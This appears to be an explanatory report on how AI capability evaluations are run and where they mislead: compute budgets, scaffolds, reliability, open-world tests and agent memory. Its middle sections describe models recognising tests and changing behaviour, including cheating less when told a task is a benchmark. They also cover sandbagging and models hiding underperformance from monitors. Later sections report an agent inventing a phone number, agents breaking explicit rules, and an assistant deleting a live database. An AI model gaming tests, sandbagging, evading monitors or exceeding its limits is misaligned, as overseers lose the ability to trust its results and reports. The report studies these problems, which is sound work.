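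### Research without a clear right answer

Measuring cost avoids some of the trouble with timing. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

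METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, which would pay for only 22 hours of human work. METR considers the human costs very uncertain. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original.

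Open-ended research has a less clear measure of success than the speedrun. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

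Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may judge an approach harshly because it differs from their own. But the agents didn't fail because the engineering tasks were too long for them. A longer time horizon on software tasks wouldn't by itself have made the results acceptable to those authors, because the agents would still have had to decide which experiments could answer the question and what conclusions the results justified.

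## When do scores understate what a system can do?

The researchers who wrote the two NeurIPS papers rejected the agents' work, which established that Opus 4.8 had failed with one scaffold and one budget. Another set-up might have produced better work. A genuine success on a benchmark proves that a system can do the task, but a failure may come from missing tools, too little computing time or bad luck. A score therefore sets no upper limit on what a model can do. It isn't always a safe lower limit either, because contamination and cheating can produce successes that the model couldn't repeat on new tasks.

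*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's ability is a claim about a test configuration unless it comes with details of how the ability was elicited. It cites an observation by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, that models often succeed with better elicitation after failing when given only a question, with no tools or scaffold.

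### Scaffolds and computing budgets

Changing the scaffold raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, notes that the prompts, scaffolds and computing budgets in tests often differ from those in real products. If a product has a better scaffold than the test, the benchmark score will understate what the system can do for the product's users.

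McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of computing budgets more systematically in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The study comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The researchers gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger token budgets than usual. They used the same scaffold throughout, which summarized earlier work when the context window filled up.

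| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

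The FrontierMath figure is rough because the sample had only 12 problems. The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro isn't surprising, since its usual budget was already large. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, yet using hundreds of times as many tokens made almost no difference. A small budget is therefore a reason to suspect that a score is too low, but the only way to find out is to test with a larger one.

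Even the larger budgets weren't always enough to show the most a model could do. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they ran out of tokens. So were all ten models tested on a related set of 71 hacking exercises, where the budget was 50 million tokens.

Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving fairly early as the budget grew, while most of the later ones kept solving more problems. A benchmark that keeps the same small budget for years therefore tends to understate what the newest models can do the most, and makes progress look slower than it is.

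### Repeated attempts

Most benchmarks give a model one attempt at each task, but a user can often try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, so it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. This matters for misuse as well as for ordinary work.

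The formula can be badly wrong if attempts aren't independent. As with time horizons, a score of 5% could mean a 5% chance on every task, or certain success on one task in 20 and no chance on the rest. In the second case, the model would still score 5% after 50 attempts at each task.

Real results are often closer to the second case. McFadyen and colleagues calculated the effect of splitting a fixed token budget between ten separate attempts instead of spending it all on one. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of tasks that models solved at least once rose only from 67.3% to 70.1%. If each attempt had an independent 67.3% chance of solving each task, ten attempts would have solved nearly every task. Some of the shortfall arises because each attempt had only a tenth of the tokens, but models also tend to get stuck in the same way each time. When models could submit unlimited answers within one attempt,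 most failed runs on this benchmark ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. Splitting the budget helped much more on Humanity's Last Exam, where the share of questions solved rose from 41.7% to 60.6%.

Failures also have to be cheap. At p = 5%, the first success takes 20 attempts on average. If each attempt costs $2 to run and $10 of someone's time to check, a solved task costs about $240. That may be a good price for fixing a hard bug, since a programmer can try fixes on a copy of the code and delete the bad ones. Repeated attempts are no use for paying invoices, because the office can't pay 19 wrong amounts before the right one.

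Finally, someone has to recognise which attempts succeeded. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. With p = 5%, an attempt produces an accepted right answer 5% of the time and an accepted wrong answer 9.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.1). Only about a third of accepted answers are then right, and more attempts don't change that share.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much systems gain from knowing when they have succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the score by 25.2 points when the scaffold told the model whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. Even the 9.3-point gain is an overestimate, because a run counted as solved if any of its answers was right. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then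 replaced it with a worse one.

### What the 82% figure measures

*The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger estimate, claiming in its subtitle that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. The team collected ten answers to each question from each of 21 models on 16 benchmarks. They then calculated the score for a system that runs every model ten times and has a perfect judge choose the best of the 210 answers to each question.

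Average accuracy rose 12.8 points, from 82.4% for the best single model on each benchmark to 95.2%. The 82% figure is a reduction in errors, so it doesn't mean that models could do several times as much as their scores suggest.

Even when improvement is measured as a reduction in errors, its size depends on how one averages. The average error rate fell from 17.6% to 4.8%, a 73% reduction. Fowler and colleagues got 82% by averaging the percentage reductions for each benchmark, which gives a lot of weight to benchmarks that models had nearly solved. Going from 97.4% to 100% on a set of Python exercises counts as a 100% reduction. The improvement on Terminal-Bench was far bigger, from 40.8% to 74.2%, but counts as only 56%.

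The perfect judge is a bigger problem, because on a benchmark it amounts to an answer key. Each question in GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, has four options. If 21 models each guessed at random, at least one would be right 99.8% of the time, and the judge would pick its answer. The combined system's score of 100% on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge. The abstract also describes the comparison as matched in cost, but the paper's results show the average cost rising from $0.17 to $9.34, about 55 times as much, even with the judge counted as free.

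Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that real judges make mistakes and cost money. They also give a lower estimate, 88.8%, for always sending a question to the model most likely to get it right. By their method, that cuts errors by 54% on average, but it still assumes someone knows which model to choose. The 95.2% is best read as what this group of models could achieve with ideal checking. Programmers with good tests might get fairly close to it, but a doctor choosing between 210 diagnoses wouldn't.

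Running one model repeatedly would also help less than combining 21 models. Fowler and colleagues' reliability scores imply that, on average, about nine in ten of a model's answers to the same question got the same mark, right or wrong. This is more evidence that many failures aren't due only to chance.

### Refusals and faulty tasks

Developers train models to refuse some dangerous requests, and a benchmark of dangerous knowledge may count a refusal as a wrong answer. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions about viruses and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly. Its score is 45%, even though it was right on 75% of the questions it answered. If it could also have correctly answered the 40 it refused, it would have scored 85% without the refusals.

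OpenAI handles this by counting refusals as successes in some of its tests of dangerous capabilities, which would give 85% here. This is a sensible upper limit, but it can make a model look more capable than its predecessor only because the new model refuses more often. 45% is a better estimate of what ordinary users will get from the model.

Faulty tasks, such as the bug fixes whose tests required a function name missing from the instructions, also make scores too low. A better scaffold or a larger budget won't reliably raise these scores, because the model's answer may already be good. Resubmitting can raise them simply by giving the model more chances to guess what the tests require. This may account for some of the 14 points that models gained from resubmitting on SWE-Bench Pro, since OpenAI estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken.

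### Models that recognise a test

All of these causes assume that the model is trying to do well, but a model might instead behave differently because it has recognised the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to tell tests from real use. The researchers showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions about where each came from. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model (guessing would give 50%). In each company's family of models, the newest did best.

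This shows that models have the ability, but not that they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. The models also relied partly on style. For instance, they all judged transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic.

Many models mention in their written reasoning, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Apollo Research ran GPT-6 Astra through six environments designed to tempt it into deception or sabotage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, says that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of effort. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how it would behave elsewhere. When OpenAI replayed real coding tasks from its own staff, the rate at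 which Astra mentioned being tested was only 9.6%, so more realistic tests seem to reduce the problem.

Models can learn to reason about how they will be graded without anyone intending it. Li and colleagues cite research in which reinforcement learning on capabilities alone led OpenAI's o3 to do this. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

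Recognising a test can raise or lower a model's score. OpenAI researchers tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations in Codex. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models did 10.2 to 37.4 points worse on the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the test's purpose, but only 22.8% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, apparently because they treated the warnings as a trick. The test and real cases matched only approximately, but recognising a test seems to have made good behaviour look worse.

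Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is an example of the opposite. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested the model in an environment where cheating was easy. Adding one sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark cut the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment.

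Anthropic has also looked for test awareness that models don't put into words, using tools that read their internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, these tools linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of how behaviour changed. The criticism is fair, since a reader can't tell from the 43% figure whether to adjust the model's results up or down.

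The main worry about capability scores is sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse than it can. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarizes Anthropic's view that a model might do this to improve its chances of deployment or to face less monitoring. Most of the direct evidence comes from models that researchers had told or trained to underperform, although *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which some models did so spontaneously. The evidence that small budgets and poor scaffolds lower scores is much stronger, but sandbagging would be the hardest of these causes to detect.

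### Looking for hidden ability

One check for deliberate underperformance comes from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory loss. On a multiple-choice test with four options, someone who knows nothing should get about 25% right. Someone who gets 10% right on a long test almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* tried this check on small language models told to underperform. The models favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers. A model that always picks the second option will score about 25%, so this check would miss it.

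Evaluators can also read a model's reasoning for signs that it is holding back, but this fails if the model leaves out what matters. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Astra followed OpenAI's instructions about the form or content of its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, 60.9% of the time when the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without its monitors noticing. This doesn't show that Astra is inclined to underperform, but it makes reasoning that looks clean less reassuring.

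Evaluators can try to bring out the ability directly through stronger prompting or further training. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some of five models to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team couldn't reliably identify which ones. Better prompts didn't consistently restore the hidden performance, but training did, even with a single correct demonstration of the task.

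The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That matters less if the goal is only to measure what a model can do, because one demonstration is unlikely to have taught it much, and most of the improvement probably came from ability the original test had missed. But the sandbagging models were stand-ins built to underperform, and a model that developed this behavior without being built to might respond differently to training. The method also needs a correct demonstration, which evaluators may not have for tasks no one has done.

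## Which evaluation methods predict real performance better?

Even if a test result reflects everything a model can do on that test, evaluators still have to work out what it means for a job the test didn't include. They can combine scores from many benchmarks, which takes the fewest resources. With more resources, they can repeat each task many times, give an agent a single long project, or study people using AI at work.

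### Inferring abilities from many scores

Errors in individual benchmarks, such as a faulty answer key or an awkward answer format, partly cancel out over many benchmarks. Psychologists rely on this when they infer a hidden trait from many imperfect questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) adapts their methods to language models. The main complication is that bigger models (those with more weights) tend to do better at almost everything, so researchers who ignore size can mistake it for a general ability.

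Kearns lets size raise a model's ability, θ, without fully determining it:

θ = w × log(n) + e

Here n is the number of weights, w is how much ability rises with size, and e is how much better or worse the model is than others of its size. The model's expected score on a multiple-choice benchmark is then

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − d)))

where c is the score from pure guessing, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. Two models with 7 billion weights start from the same estimate, and their scores then pull the estimates apart. The full version has five abilities, and each benchmark draws on them in different proportions.

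Kearns applied this to 4,395 openly available models and 19 sets of puzzles from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, such as spotting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. A standard analysis that ignored model size found one dominant ability, which explained 72% of the variation the puzzle sets shared. Kearns's method found three substantial abilities, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant ability was a stand-in for size. But a version of the method that kept the curve and dropped the size term gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the different result seems to come from the curve.

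Kearns tested the method's predictions by hiding one puzzle set at a time, estimating abilities from the other 18, and then using the weakest 80% of scores on the hidden set to predict the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, on a scale that stretches out differences near the lowest and highest possible scores. Predicting from model size alone gave an error of 3.561, and an existing method that also infers abilities from scores gave 1.473. Scores on other puzzles were therefore much better predictors than model size. The advantage over the existing method wasn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single puzzle set. The test also used puzzles to predict other puzzles in the same benchmark, which is very different from predicting how well a model will do practical work such as handling invoices.

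Developers rarely publish the size of their strongest models, so Epoch AI's Capabilities Index works from scores alone. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the formula behind it:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is again how sharply scores rise. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. This lets us compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. For example, suppose a is 1 on two benchmarks. On the easier one, model X scores 27% and model Y scores 73%, which puts Y two units above X. On the harder one, Y scores 27% and model Z scores 50%, which puts Z one unit above Y and so three above X.

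The objection to the index is that it ranks models without really measuring the gaps between them. Suppose three models score 50%, 73% and 88% on one benchmark. On Epoch AI's curve, the two gaps between them are equal. On another standard S-shaped curve, the complementary log-log, the second gap is only three quarters as large as the first, although the order is the same. Data from many benchmarks can favour one curve over another, but only if all the benchmarks follow curves of the same shape, which there is little reason to expect.

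Even with the right curve, the distances would only measure success on benchmark questions. Doubling the odds of a right answer on a bookkeeping exam doesn't make someone twice as good a bookkeeper. The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. If benchmark makers add a lot of reasoning tests just as developers start training models to reason, the index may rise faster even though models aren't improving any faster at anything else.

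The arbitrary distances between scores on the index hardly matter for choosing between two models, but they matter a lot for arguing that AI progress has accelerated. An index like this can still be useful for forecasting if someone has checked how its scores relate to the outcome. Naam used such a relation to estimate time horizons, though he had to assume that it still held for the newest models.

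Agents' rankings are also easier to predict than their scores when the scaffold changes. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) tried to predict agents' scores on eight whole benchmarks from a fraction of the tasks. The best predictions explained 90% of the variation in scores when the data came from similar agents, but only 65% for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold. Even for those agents, the predictions put about nine in ten pairs in the right order.

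Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed, since a task that everyone passes or everyone fails can't distinguish one agent from another. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks, a worthwhile saving when a single run of GAIA, a benchmark of web research and file handling, cost a median of $140 and as much as $2,829. Finding out whether an agent will reach a particular score still requires running the whole benchmark.

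### Measuring reliability

An average score also doesn't show whether an agent would succeed at the same task again. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering to measure reliability, which it divides into consistency (getting the same result each time), robustness (coping with reworded requests and failing tools), predictability (being less confident when wrong) and safety (doing limited damage when things go wrong).

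Consistency matters most when an agent has to succeed every time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them succeed is p^k. For an agent with a 90% success rate and eight attempts, this is

0.9^8 ≈ 43%

As with repeated attempts at a hard problem, the formula assumes that each attempt is independent. An agent that always succeeds on the same nine tasks in ten also averages 90%, but it would pass those nine tasks all eight times. A benchmark that runs each task once can't distinguish between these two agents.

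Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in GAIA and in a cleaned-up part of τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. Reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA it had become no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, which users need in order to decide which answers to check.

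Part of the slow improvement may come from how the researchers define consistency. For a task on which an agent succeeds a share p of the time, they calculate

(2p − 1)²

An agent that fails a task in all five runs gets a consistency score of 1, the same as an agent that passes all five. If the failing agent's successor passes four of the five, consistency on that task falls to 0.36, though any user would prefer the successor. The overall reliability score also penalizes an agent for reaching the same result by different steps. This is fair if an auditor has to follow the steps, but otherwise the variation may not matter.

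These measurements are expensive. Five identical runs and five with reworded instructions would cost about $1,400 on GAIA at the median price, not counting tests with broken tools. The measurements also haven't been validated against real deployments. Rabanser and colleagues mention incidents such as an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleting a live database, but they don't test whether their measures would have predicted them. They argue convincingly that the reliability people should demand depends on the agent's autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten can be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

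### One long task in the real world

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues for giving agents a few long, messy tasks, often with real websites and customers, and closely studying the records of what the agents did. People may step in when something unrelated to the agent's ability gets in the way, as long as they document how they intervened.

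In their first test, they asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into the App Store. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Coding benchmarks don't cover most of this work. Apple approved the app ten days later. The agent needed human help five times, but only once because of its own mistake, when it lost track of login details it already had. The test cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app accounted for only $25, and the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied.

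The records also showed problems that Apple's approval alone would not have shown. The agent gave Apple an invented phone number instead of asking for a real one. Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent that they would judge it on how much avoidable help it needed, which may have encouraged it to make up the number. The app also has a sound switch that does nothing.

A single success gives very little information about an agent's usual success rate, since even an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time could produce one. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests can't rank models, but see them as an early warning of what many agents may soon do. They told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, in case people started using agents to flood the App Store with apps.

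Agents tested on the open internet may also find a solution there. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this by using unpublished papers when they tested Opus 4.8 on AI research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls this a shadow evaluation, because the agent shadows a study that people have already done. It also reports that the agents broke explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to ask for a review and how long the paper could be. Buntz (2026), in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, puts the budget at $3,000, so this kind of test is affordable. It is harder to find researchers willing to share unpublished work and judge the results.

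### Field experiments and usage records

None of the methods described so far measures whether people do better with a system than without it. For that, researchers need an experiment with a comparison group, like METR's trials with software developers. These experiments give the most direct evidence of uplift, but they require many samples of work. For example, if managers accept 50% of reports written without AI and 60% of those written with it, an experiment needs about 385 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. By the time researchers have collected that many, the model may be out of date.

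Usage records are quicker and can cover thousands of real tasks, but they have the same selection problem as OpenAI's published figures. A company could partly fix this by randomly sending each request to one of two models. Both models would then get the same mix of work, so their success rates could be compared fairly. The comparison still wouldn't show how people would have managed without either model.

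### Scoring improvement over many attempts

Most evaluations test an agent on every task as if it were new to the job. In the imaginary office, the employee and the model both handled 80% of invoices correctly in the first month, so a test then would not have shown the difference that mattered by month six.

A repeated-exposure test would give an agent a long series of similar jobs, with corrections after each one, and score how quickly it improves. The office could let the agent keep notes while it processes 200 invoices in random order. A second copy would process the same invoices, but the office would erase its notes after each one. Without the second copy, a run of easy invoices at the end could look like learning. If both copies got 80% right at first, and the one with notes rose to 90% while the other stayed at 80%, the ten-point difference would be due to experience.

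This kind of test is slow because the agent needs feedback on each job before it can start the next, and evaluators have to repeat the whole series to rule out luck. But it can reveal changes that a success rate wouldn't show. While the app-building agent was waiting for Apple, it started handing status checks to other agents and keeping shorter notes, without anyone suggesting it. Its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

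### How to test the forecasts

The best way to find out which of these methods predicts real performance is to make forecasts from each before deployment and check them afterwards. The forecaster has to choose the outcome in advance, such as the share of invoices that accountants accept without correction in the third month. The forecaster also has to fix the rule for turning scores into forecasts in advance, since otherwise it is easy to adjust it until it fits the results.

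The test also needs many different systems. A thousand invoices from each of three models would give three precise success rates, but only three cases for judging whether higher scores go with better work. Some of the systems should have mediocre scores. If companies deploy only models that score above 90%, the scores will barely differ and will seem to predict little, even if the excluded models would have done worse work. Work should go to the systems at random, so that the best ones don't get all the hard cases, and the people judging it shouldn't know which system did it.

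Forecasts also have to be more accurate than a simple guess. Suppose benchmark scores lead to forecasts of 85%, 70% and 60% for three models, which then achieve 70%, 55% and 45%. The forecasts rank the models correctly, but an office that needed at least 60% would have accepted all three when only one was good enough. Guessing 50% for every model would have produced a smaller average squared error (150, compared with 225).

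No published study seems to meet all these conditions. Ndzomga came closest to the right procedure by predicting each new agent's benchmark score from data on earlier agents. The predicted and actual orders had a rank correlation of 0.90, and the best predictions explained 71% of the variation in scores. But the forecasts also used the new agent's own results on some of the tasks, and they predicted a benchmark score rather than real-world performance.

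METR's study of software maintainers used a much better outcome, whether the people who run real projects would accept the code, but it made no forecast. Naam made his comparison with success rates at OpenAI and Google only after the companies had published them. Both companies are in a good position to run a proper test, because they evaluate models before release and record how well agents do their staff's work. They could publish a forecast for each new model before staff start using it.

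## What can a model learn on the job while its weights stay fixed?

A model with frozen weights can do a job better in its sixth month than in its first, but only if the text in its context window improves. People can supply instructions or examples for in-context learning. The scaffold can also use retrieval, which means searching documents such as the company's policies and copying the relevant passages into the window. Those documents contain only what somebody has already written down, but external memory lets an agent keep what it finds out for itself.

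*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) lists the advantages of storing experience in notes outside the weights. Notes are easy to update, and old ones stay unchanged, whereas further training might overwrite what a model knew. The main drawback is the time it takes to search the notes.

*Memento-Skills* (2026), which describes one such system, expresses the idea as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, the chance that an agent takes action a in situation s is

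P(a | s) = Σ μ(c | s) × p(a | s, c)

Here c is a note, μ(c | s) is the chance that the system retrieves that note in this situation, and p(a | s, c) is the chance that the frozen model takes the action after reading it. The sum runs over all the notes in memory. Experience can add better notes or improve the search, but it can't change p. Suppose the office's model gets a tricky kind of invoice right 80% of the time with the right note and 20% without it, and the search finds the note 60% of the time. The model will get 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56% of these invoices right. A perfect search would raise this to 80%, and any further gain would require a better note or a better model.

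### From a mistake to a rule

Suppose the office's model pays both invoices from the supplier that bills twice every December. The accountant cancels the second payment and records why. The scaffold then gives the model the whole exchange and the correction, and prompts it to write a lesson. The model writes that it should hold the second invoice and ask the purchasing department when this supplier sends two for the same amount in December. A year later, the model searches its notes before paying, finds the lesson and holds the second invoice. If it doesn't search, or searches for the wrong thing, it will probably make the same mistake again.

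In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested a loop like this on the 97 banking tasks in τ-bench. In each task, an agent talks to a customer played by another language model and uses the bank's software. The agent has to look up the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents, and it succeeds if the bank's database ends up in the right state.

The researchers ran all 97 tasks in four rounds, so the agent tried every task once before repeating any. The baseline agent could search the policy documents but kept no notes. A second agent was told after each conversation whether it had succeeded, and could record what had worked or warn against what had failed. A third also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. It had to write a rule describing the situation and what to do, and the software rejected any rule that left out an essential detail, such as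 a product name.

| Model | No notes | Told only whether it succeeded | Also given the correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% |

These success rates are averages over all four rounds, including the first, when the agents had no notes on any of the tasks. By the fourth round, the agents that received corrections solved 23 of the 97 tasks with Mistral Large and 48 with Sonnet 5.

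That is a big improvement, but Sonnet 5 still failed about half the tasks in the last round, and it failed 35 tasks in all four rounds despite receiving the correct solutions. To pass a task, it had to find its rule, recognise that the new conversation matched it, and carry out every step with a customer who behaved a little differently each time. Carrying out the steps must be part of the difficulty, because the best published results on these tasks are only about 40% even when models get the essential policy documents in their instructions.

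All three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested. Each result comes from a single run, and the feedback was always correct, which it wouldn't be in a real bank.

### Do the lessons help with new problems?

By the end of the first round, the agents had notes on dozens of other tasks, but these seem to have helped very little. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in that round, compared with 6 for the baseline, and Sonnet 5 solved 26, compared with 22. Nearly all of the improvement came when the agents attempted the same tasks again. Tablan and colleagues suggest that each task depends on its own rule, so a lesson from one was little help on the others. If so, their experiment is good evidence that agents can learn on jobs where the same situations recur, but it doesn't test whether they can learn on more varied ones.

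The notes also helped a model that hadn't written them. When Mistral Large read a fixed copy of Sonnet 5's notes, its success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9%, more than the 24% it reached in the last round with its own notes. Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral Large's notes. The gains seem to differ mainly because one set of notes covered more tasks than the other. On tasks that the model reading the notes had never solved alone but the model that wrote them had, the reading model succeeded in about 31% of attempts in both directions, though one direction had only seven such tasks. A company might therefore be able to keep much of what its agents have learned when it switches to a new model.

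*Memento-Skills* did test its system on new questions. The system's notes are "skills", small folders of instructions and code. When the system gets an answer wrong, it identifies the skill most responsible, rewrites it, runs an automatic test and undoes the change if the test fails. If a skill keeps failing, the system creates a new one. The language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, stayed frozen, though the team trained a much smaller model to choose between skills.

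The system practised on 788 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and then got 38.7% of 342 new ones right. A version that could retrieve skills but not improve them got 17.9%. On GAIA, after 100 practice questions, the two versions scored 66.0% and 52.3%, a difference of about nine questions out of 65. The GAIA questions had so little in common that the system never used most of the skills it had improved during practice on the test questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, it often reused a skill from one biology question on another.

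These comparisons probably overstate how much the practice helped. On its first pass through the practice questions, the full system already answered 65.1% correctly on GAIA and 30.8% on Humanity's Last Exam. On new questions, it scored about one point higher on GAIA and eight points higher on Humanity's Last Exam. The true benefit could be larger than these differences, because the system was already collecting skills during the first pass and the practice questions may have been easier. Still, both results suggest that skills carry over to similar questions and hardly at all to unrelated ones.

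### Notes that make an agent worse

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests agents through repeated exposure in six fields and compares each agent with a copy that has no memory of earlier problems. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic labels and scores higher if it uses fewer exploratory searches. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

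The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each agent achieved:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points it could have gained, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in the context window and no separate memory system, had a gain of 25.4%. The researchers also compared several kinds of memory using GPT-5.4.

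| What GPT-5.4 could look back on | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Its whole history | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| The ten most relevant notes, chosen by a system called Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| A playbook updated after each problem, kept by a system called ACE | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| A notepad that it edited itself | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Agents often stuck to early conclusions after feedback had shown those conclusions were wrong. They clearly learned in sales forecasting, but learned almost nothing when comparing epidemiological studies, where coincidental patterns seem to have misled them. The tests favoured keeping the whole history, though, because each series had fewer than a hundred problems. After a year of work, an agent's history might not fit in the context window.

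Repeatedly rewriting notes can be especially harmful. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes. They showed the model the correct solutions one at a time and had it revise its notes after each. After ten rounds, it solved about 54% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so bad information can't explain the drop. Each revision lost some details or merged lessons from different kinds of puzzle, and the next revision started from those damaged notes.

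In another of their tests, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% with constantly rewritten notes and 76.6% when it kept the original worked examples. Newer models that managed their own notes improved at first and then got worse. After 400 steps, GPT-5.5 scored 68%, ten points below its score without notes, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 48%, still eight points above its score without them. Notes can therefore help or hurt in the long run, so an agent that adds to them for months needs regular checks that they still help.

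Notes can also be accurate but irrelevant. *PATH-Bench* (2026) found that agents with several kinds of memory sometimes did worse than the same model with none, and concluded that they were bad at judging whether a stored experience applied to the current task.

### Fitting a thousand sessions into one window

Keeping every session in its original form would avoid damage from rewriting, but it would take too much space. If a session uses 20,000 tokens, a thousand sessions use 20 million, 20 times the size of a one-million-token context window. An agent that handles ten cases a day would reach a thousand sessions in 100 working days. It must then either compress the sessions or search them.

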